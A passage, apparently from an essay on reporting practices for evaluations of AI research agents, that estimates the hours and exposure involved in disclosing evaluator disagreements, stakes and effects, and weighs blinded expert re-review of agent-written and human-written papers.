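| Changed decisions | 1.5 hours for about 18 short entries | Low here, higher for security tests | Low |
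| Disagreement | 3 hours | Low | Moderate, especially for junior staff |
| Evaluator effect | 20 to 40 hours | High, if outsiders read unpublished studies | Moderate for the original judges |
| What is withheld | 1 hour | Low, if the entry describes only the type of material | Low |

Seven of the fields would take about 14 hours in total. The field for evaluator effects would take longer than all the others combined. Two outside experts on each of the two topics could review the agent's paper, and the four reviews would take five hours each, or 20 hours in total. If the experts also reviewed the original studies, without knowing who wrote which paper, the reviews would take 40 hours, and readers could see whether outsiders found the same gap in quality between people and agents.

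Hiding which papers came from an agent would be difficult, though, because the agent's personality paper had no charts in its main text, while the original had 15 figures. Reviewers would probably guess. The version that takes less work avoids this problem by telling the experts that an agent wrote the paper. It would still show whether the first judges were unusually harsh, but any prejudice against AI writing would affect both groups. Kapoor and Narayanan's team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, so they could have spared 20 more for a second opinion on the scores.

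Personal exposure is harder to estimate in hours. Africa's aside about missing the point is among the most informative sentences in either review, and it became public even though Africa thought it unsuitable for a formal review. Reviewers who expect publication may leave such remarks out. A team could invite the same information without surprising them by asking separately, "How does this differ from what you would have done?"

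Three of the eight fields (who did what, which decisions changed, and what is withheld) mostly repeat what a good methods section already contains, as does the part of the fourth field that names the funders. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an earlier essay from the same project, advises evaluators to specify how much human help they allow, and to release and analyse the logs. Evaluators who follow this advice could put a page reference in those fields and save most of the time needed to fill them in.

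A methods section usually has no place for evaluators' stakes, expectations, disagreements or effects on the result. Kirgis and colleagues reported much of this anyway, but spread it across a survey table, a section on bias, several footnotes and the author contributions.
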